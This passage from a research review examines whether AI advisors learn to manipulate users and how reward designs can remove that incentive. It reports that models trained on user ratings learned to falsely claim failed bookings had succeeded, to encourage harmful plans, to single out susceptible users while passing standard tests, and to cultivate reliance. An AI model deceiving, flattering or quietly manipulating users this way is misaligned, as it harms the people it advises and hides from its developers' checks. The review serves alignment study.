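The AI's instructions probably explain much of the contrast between the two donation experiments, although the stakes and the models differed too. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, while Maier and colleagues only told theirs about the decision and asked it to stay on topic. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, however, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. It also endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. An advisor that endorses everyone's plans will have little effect on the average decision, though it could still make people more confident in bad decisions.

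### Does training on feedback produce influence?

An AI can learn to persuade people without being instructed to if its training rewards persuasion. User ratings may do little to prevent this. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 86% of people who discussed an emotional problem with an AI that had a hidden goal found it helpful, compared with 87% of those who used a neutral AI. Training an AI on those ratings would therefore barely discourage it from manipulating people.

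*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the model and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

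Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users' harmful plans, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Here the model's advice affected its reward by changing users' beliefs and decisions, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

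They then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with everybody else. An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of good ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%:

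| The model's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | 80.2% |

Targeting gives the highest approval, but only by 1.2 percentage points, so a developer tracking average approval would hardly notice it. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal it either, since the model's scores after training with 2% susceptible users were no different from before.

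Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so their experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful advice. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify such people if they exist. The models are now old, although harmful behaviour also increased in larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the main model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues did this for questions about long stories. For programming tasks, they instead used a simple automatic test that imitated how people check code. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about the stories,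 and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

Training seemed to increase over-reliance. It raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed the share that was correct. In one of the story setups, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, this rate rose by 18 points.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to give answers that sound correct. A developer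 would normally treat both problems as serious bugs.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They can't attribute the whole change to the fixes, because when they restored the bugs but kept the newer model, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, though it hardly improved. They also didn't repeat the tests with people. Still, the original result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

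Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, but they note that products in real use have learned to mislead people from users' feedback, not from the paid annotators that standard RLHF relies on. Williams and colleagues explain that this difference matters because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. When it is trained on users' ratings, it can learn what works on a particular kind of user.

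### What people approve of

Research on newer models has examined what people approve of more than the effects of training on their approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They used software to flag conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which the person left a moral judgement or a personal decision to the AI. Among conversations that users rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs up more often than average.

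This might mean that people like handing over their judgement, but they might equally have been rating the AI's warmth or its help with a subject that mattered to them. The comparison also includes only people who chose to leave a rating. But Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Preference models predict which of two replies people would prefer, and their scores can serve as a reward in training.

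Two experiments with people support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 online workers pairs of replies to personal questions. In each pair, one reply gave a verdict or a decision, and the other came from a model retrained to leave the judgement to the person. The workers preferred the verdicts overall, but when asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's. Retraining may have made the replies worse in other ways, which could explain part of the overall preference for verdicts.

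In the other experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled versions of an AI (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). One affirmed their views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed them. They were more likely to say that it understood them and was easy to talk to than that it gave the most objective advice.

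A developer who rewards a model for immediate approval would therefore probably reward it for sometimes affirming users and sometimes making decisions for them. None of these results shows how much current models learned either behavior from such a reward, since models also learn both from human writing.

### Does reliance grow with use?

People seem to be leaving more of their personal judgements to AI. Cheng and colleagues counted oracle requests, which leave the judgement to the AI, in 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, donated by 52 people. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over that time (r = 0.80). Requests to make a decision or interpret a situation became more common, while requests for options became less common.

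They also analysed about 68,000 public prompts, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Among the personal questions in the 2023–2024 set, requests to interpret or judge something became more common, but only requests to interpret rose significantly as a share of all prompts in that set. The remaining 8,526 prompts were all from 2026, so they can't show a trend.

Several things besides growing dependence could explain the rise. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, so it made sense to ask it for more. The 52 donors may not be typical, because they already used AI regularly for personal matters and each had more than 50 conversations with it. Attitudes to AI may also have changed, and they seem to affect what people ask for. In an experiment with 520 people, oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to an AI but only 11.1% of messages to a partner participants believed was human. That partner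 was really an AI playing a person, so its style of reply may also have contributed to the difference.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar trend in Claude conversations that users had rated. The share with a moderate or severe flag rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers caution that the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Even the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. The flags mostly record a risk of harm, but some users sent personal messages the AI had written and later said they regretted it.

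To separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from these wider changes, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to an affirming, challenging or neutral AI, or to a control group without one. People with an AI discussed a personal topic with it every other day. By the end, those with the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people with the neutral AI.

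That difference appeared early and persisted, so it isn't evidence that reliance kept growing. People with the affirming AI also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, but these didn't strengthen over the three weeks. The only measure from individual sessions that increased was how well people felt the AI understood them, and it increased with the neutral AI too. These measures are all self-reported, so they may reflect how much people enjoyed the conversations rather than whom they would really ask for advice. But the AI remembered nothing between sessions, and a product with memory might have a stronger effect.

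As a measure of behaviour, Cheng and colleagues counted oracle requests in the conversations of 1,015 people from this experiment. The requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Because people were randomly assigned, the AI's behaviour probably caused the difference, though it is only about one message in 100. Affirmation can't be the whole explanation, since the challenging AI had about the same effect. Perhaps people are more likely to ask an AI to take sides when it has already done so.

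The share of oracle requests rose significantly over the three weeks with the affirming AI (r = 0.62, p = 0.03) but not with the neutral one (r = 0.40, p = 0.19). This doesn't establish that affirmation makes reliance grow, because both correlations are positive and the difference in significance doesn't show that the two trends differ. Making an oracle request also isn't the same as acting on the advice.

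### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows an advisor that increased people's reliance because its training rewarded that. Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback, but the feedback came from simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues followed real people for weeks, but set the AI's behaviour with prompts rather than through training. The ratings of Claude can't test Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, because they compare different conversations rather than the same person before and after becoming more reliant.

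In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same model differently. They would train one on people's ratings across many weeks of conversations, so that making people more reliant could increase its reward. They would train the other to give the best answer to each question separately. New people would be randomly assigned to one of the two advisors for several weeks and regularly asked questions with known answers, with the advisor giving wrong advice on some. If people with the first advisor increasingly switched to its wrong answers, and people with the second didn't, the first advisor's reward would be the likely cause.

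Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly training a model on real people's feedback, as such a test would require, is expensive and, in settings like theirs, possibly unethical. Researchers could reduce the ethical problem by using low-stakes questions, such as trivia or route planning, and telling participants the right answers at the end.

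## Removing the advisor's gain from influence

Developers don't need to wait for that experiment. They can change the reward or the deployment so that an AI no longer gains reward by influencing people through its advice. The main proposals all involve tradeoffs, and most leave the AI another way to gain from influence.

### Why ordinary accuracy scores fail

In the earlier example, an advisor with a squared-error reward gained by understating option A's 60% chance of success so that the person chose option B, which had a 10% chance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric score can remove this gain if the person always picks the option that looks best. A symmetric score treats success and failure alike, so an 80% forecast of success earns as much when the option succeeds as an 80% forecast of failure earns when it fails.

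Suppose each option either succeeds or fails, and let G(p) be the average score for an honest forecast about an option with success chance p. The advisor can always get the person to choose the worse option by talking down the better one, and can then forecast the worse option honestly. The advisor gains from this whenever G is higher for the worse option, so removing the temptation requires that G never fall as p rises. But a symmetric score has G(p) = G(1 − p), so if G never falls, it must be flat. Every forecast then earns the same on average, so the advisor has no reason to be accurate.

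### Trying every option sometimes

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, solve the problem by changing how the person chooses. The person gives every option some chance of being chosen, and the developer divides the advisor's score by that chance. If π_a is the probability of choosing option a, f_a is the forecast and y_a is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected penalty is

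$$\sum_a \pi_a\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_a-y_a)^2\big]}{\pi_a}=\sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[(f_a-y_a)^2\big]$$

The probabilities cancel, so on average the advisor pays for its errors on every option, whichever one the person tends to choose. Suppose the person takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

| Forecasts | Penalty if the person always picks the better-looking option | Penalty with random choice and division |
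|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 60%, B 10%) | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 |
| False (A 5%, B 10%) | 0.09 | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 |

Lying used to cut the penalty and now almost doubles it. The figures in the last column would be the same whether the person split their choices 50–50 or 99–1. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have to prepare for all of them.

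The drawback is that the person sometimes takes the worse option. With a 90–10 split, their chance of success falls from 60% to 55%. A 99–1 split lowers it only to 59.5%, but then the advisor learns about B from one case in 100, with an enormous penalty of 81 if B succeeds. As Hudson notes, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

Every option must have some chance of being chosen, however bad it is, and a doctor can't prescribe a harmful drug at random to keep an AI honest. Hudson adds that the division requires the exact probabilities with which people choose, and people may not know them. But they can decide on the probabilities after reading the forecasts, then let software make the random draw. The method would suit choices such as the layout of a web page much better than medical ones.

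The method also assumes that the advisor has no other stake in the decision. If a bank's AI earned commission when customers chose a particular fund, an unbiased score wouldn't offset the commission. According to Chen and colleagues, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate such advisors for decisions they dislike, but it assumes the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast.

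In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scores of this kind to train simulated agents that held different information about a repeated choice. Simulations can test whether the score works as a training signal, but not whether people would accept choosing at random.

### Paying for results

A developer can instead reward the advisor according to the result. If the advisor earns one point when the chosen option succeeds and nothing when it fails, recommending A earns it 0.6 points on average and recommending B earns it 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that such rewards can get an expert to recommend the option that is best for someone who wants to maximise expected value. The person can follow the recommendation every time and never has to choose at random.

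Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an advisor that gives both a recommendation and a forecast of what will happen if the person follows it. One payment that makes both honest in the two-option example is

$$2fy-f^2$$

where f is the forecast for the chosen option and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest forecast earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, and any other forecast for the same option earns less. Othman and Sandholm's proof doesn't rule this out, because the payment isn't symmetric. It pays more for success than for failure.

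If an advisor is paid for results, it can still gain by influencing the person's decision, but only by bringing about what the person wants. This works only if the payment measures what they want. Hudson objects that someone's preferences over every outcome are often hard to specify, and that some outcomes could change those preferences or the person's ability to report them honestly. The forecasts also have some value in themselves, since a person who sees them can weigh the outcomes. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider that gathering information may have a cost to the expert that the decision maker never observes. Hudson describes their solution as a reward proportional to the value of the outcome.

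### Asking for ratings later

People don't have to specify their preferences in advance if they can rate the outcome afterwards. Rating the outcome also prevents an assistant from earning a high reward just by making a good first impression. An assistant that falsely claims to have booked a hotel may get a thumbs up at the time, but not after the person arrives and finds no booking.

Delaying feedback makes training slower and the reward noisier. Breast screening would need years of follow-up, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Many users will never return to leave a rating, and those who do may be reacting to luck or to something that has happened since the advice.

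A developer should ask people how well things turned out, not whether the advice seemed accurate. Suppose the advisor says that A has a 5% chance of success and B has 10%, when A's chance is actually 60%. The person chooses B and fails. If the developer asks whether the advice was accurate, the person will probably say yes, because the advisor warned them that B was unlikely to work and they never find out A's real chance. Even when asked how things turned out, someone who has come to depend on the advisor may rate the advisor generously.

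### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, an AI whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. Suppose a hospital's AI forecasts which patients will deteriorate overnight. Nurses normally read the forecasts and act on them, which changes what happens. Under the proposal, the AI commits to each forecast, and software then hides a random 5% of them until the next morning. The developer scores only the hidden ones. Nurses can't act on a forecast they haven't seen, so the AI can't raise its score by influencing them, and the developer can use an ordinary accuracy score.

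The hospital gives up the benefit of the advice for 5% of patients. The software also has to wait until the AI has made its forecasts before choosing which to hide. If the AI could tell in advance which forecasts people would read, nothing would reward it for making those forecasts honestly.

The score rewards forecasts of what happens *without* the advice, which aren't enough to answer every question. In the two-option example, a person who would choose A without advice never tries B on the unread occasions, so the advisor has no reason to be honest about B. The person could toss a coin on those occasions so that B is sometimes tried. If 10% of cases go unread, their overall chance of success is then 57.5%. This method also relies on random choice, but only when the advice is unread, so people who have read the advice never have to act against it.

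The forecasts that people read could still affect later scores. If the developer trained the AI to maximise its total score over a year, the AI could raise that score by using those forecasts to push nurses into rigid routines that made the unread cases easier to predict. To avoid this, the developer has to train the AI on each forecast separately.

### Ignoring gains that come from changing the person

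Another approach keeps the advice visible but stops training from rewarding certain effects on the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that travel along permitted paths. According to Carroll and colleagues, the developer picks out a "delicate state", meaning the parts of the person that the AI should have no incentive to change, such as moods or beliefs. The developer also specifies how that state would have developed naturally. If Z(m) is the state after message m and Z_0 is the natural state, training uses

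$$U(m,Z_0)\quad\text{instead of}\quad U(m,Z(m))$$

The developer could treat reliance as delicate, but not all beliefs, because useful advice changes what the person believes about the case. In Oberman's model, if training fixes ε at its natural level in the reliance bonus, αε, a message that cultivates reliance loses the advisor 0.1 and gains it nothing later, so the best strategy is always to answer, however long the relationship lasts.

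The natural state is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much a person would have relied on a different advisor. Carroll and colleagues warn against using the person's starting point as the baseline, because many changes are good, such as becoming better informed by reading the news. A comparison group with another advisor would be a better baseline, but it would only give averages, not individual estimates.

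Partial corrections can fail in long relationships. Suppose the true value of α is 1, but the developer estimates 0.8 and subtracts 0.8ε from each rating. The remaining 0.2ε still rewards reliance. With the numbers used earlier for Oberman's model, cultivating is no longer worthwhile for the advisor if a reward one round later counts 95% as much as a reward now, but it is still worthwhile at 99%.

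Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of design as *hiding* an incentive. The advice still changes the person, but training ignores that effect, so the advisor has no incentive either to make people dependent or to avoid doing so. To discourage dependence, a developer has to add a penalty, which again requires an estimate of the natural state.

### Caps and resets

Oberman considers two limits a developer can place on the relationship without changing the reward. A cap keeps the share of decisions in which the person follows the advice below some level, whatever the advisor says. For example, an employer could hide the advice in a random fifth of cases, which caps reliance at 80%. Checking at launch that people rarely follow the advice isn't a cap, because the advisor's later messages can raise their reliance.

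If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and a round's value counts γ times as much as that of the round before, a cap of ε̄ limits the loss in what they can guarantee themselves to

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.95, the highest possible total is 20. A cap of 1% limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5% allows the loss of all 20. The bound is this weak because a single piece of bad advice can spoil all the later rounds. Where rounds don't affect each other, as in Oberman's example of the hard and easy tasks, a cap of 20% limits the loss to 20%. In either case, the advisor usually still gains by encouraging reliance up to the cap. The cap also blocks good advice.

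A reset returns the person's reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, so the advisor has less time to profit from cultivating it. In Oberman's example, one cultivating message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a session of τ rounds that starts with no reliance, cultivating in the first round therefore gains

$$0.01\,\big(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{\,\tau-1}\big)$$

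With 15 rounds the gain is 0.097, which doesn't cover the cost, so the best strategy is never to cultivate. A 16th round raises the gain to 0.102, which is enough to make cultivating the best strategy. The threshold depends on numbers Oberman chose for illustration, so 15 isn't a recommendation for real products.

It is also unclear how a developer would reset a person, since clearing the AI's memory doesn't clear the person's habit of following its advice. It would be more practical to train the advisor only on rewards from within a single short session. Training then can't reward the advisor for cultivating reliance that carries over into later sessions. But incentives can also come from outside training. Hudson mentions economic competition as one way a system could come to influence outcomes without its developer intending it. If a company keeps whichever version of its advisor brings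 users back most often, it again favors advisors that cultivate reliance.

Resets deprive users of an assistant that remembers their circumstances. They also don't restore skills that people have lost through lack of practice.

Neither limit undoes past steering. Suppose an advisor recommends selling the family business in every round, and a cap ensures that the owner follows only 5% of the advice. After 50 rounds, there is a 92% chance that the owner has sold. Lowering reliance then doesn't bring the business back. Resets have the same weakness if the advisor can build up some influence in each session. Oberman supports both limits with proofs and numerical checks, not with experiments on people.

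### Making advisors compete

Hudson proposes scoring two or more advisors against each other. Each advisor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

$$S_i=s(f_{i,a},y_a)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(f_{j,a},y_a)$$

Here n is the number of advisors, a is the option the person chose, and s is an ordinary accuracy score. If the person chooses something easy to forecast, accurate advisors all score better by the same amount, so the differences between their scores stay the same. An advisor therefore gains nothing by steering the person towards predictable options.

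The person also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main result, the person believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose two advisors both say that A has a 5% chance and B has 10%. The person chooses B, and both advisors score zero. If one advisor instead reports A's true chance of 60%, the person believes it and chooses A, and the honest advisor wins by 0.30 on average. An advisor also gains by abandoning a shared exaggeration. If both say that B has a 90% chance, either can switch to the true 10%. The person still chooses B because the other advisor says 90%, and the honest advisor wins by 0.64.

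Hudson proves that the person ends up with the best option whenever the advisors are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain by changing its forecasts alone. He also proves that no other kind of symmetric score achieves this, so a developer is unlikely to get the same incentive by accident. The result depends on several conditions:

- All of the advisors know the true chances.
- The person sticks to the rule, even when this means ignoring a pessimistic forecast that might be right. With two advisors, averaging their forecasts also works for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more, all of them might understate the best option so badly that no single advisor could correct the average. The person can prevent this by occasionally leaving a random advisor out.
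- The advisors care only about their scores. Two AI systems that both earned commission on B could both gain by promoting it.

The condition about knowledge is probably the hardest to meet. Chen and colleagues give an example in which it isn't met and an expert gains by steering a company to the worse option. The company is choosing between solar and wind energy, using a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is 33%. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

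Competition also gives advisors only a weak incentive to be honest about options that the person won't choose. To get honest forecasts for those options, the person has to choose them sometimes. Chen and colleagues' method requires trying every option, but under suitable rules the person can try only the options they would be willing to take.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the decision. With an ordinary score, the networks became better at forecasting the chosen action. Their forecasts across all the actions improved at first but then got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second test, the competitive score also reduced manipulation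 that the networks had already learned. A version that compared two different forecasts from one network did this faster than training that ignored the network's effect on the decision. Hudson acknowledges that this was a toy environment. Because the competing forecasts came from the same network, the test gives little evidence about rivals with very different knowledge.

Competition can make advice less honest if the advisors compete to influence the final decision instead of to be accurate. Liu and Sinchaisri's advisor had this kind of goal, and it overstated its figure to offset a personal AI. They show that penalizing the advisor for departing from a reference figure moves its advice closer to that figure. In the earlier example, where the right figure was 100 and the advisor said 108, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance from 100 would bring the advice down to about 105. The distortion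 shrinks as the penalty grows, but no finite penalty removes it completely.

An organisation might also set an advisor against the person who makes the decisions, to find out which should have the final say. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) mathematically analyses such a contest, in which both sides want only to win. An observer sees the decisions, the advice and the results of the options chosen, but not what would have happened if rejected advice had been followed. The observer scores each case and compares the average score with a fixed standard. Some scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run if both sides choose at the same time, but no scoring rule can do this in general if one side sees the other's choice first.

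Even when a rule works, the contest makes decisions worse. With two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can also guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and choosing at random already guarantees half. A decision maker who wants to win the contest has reason to pick options that make their own record look good, even if another option would be better for everyone else. Babichenko also assumes that the better-informed side knows everything the other side knows and more. This is rarely true of a doctor and an AI, since each usually has information the other lacks.
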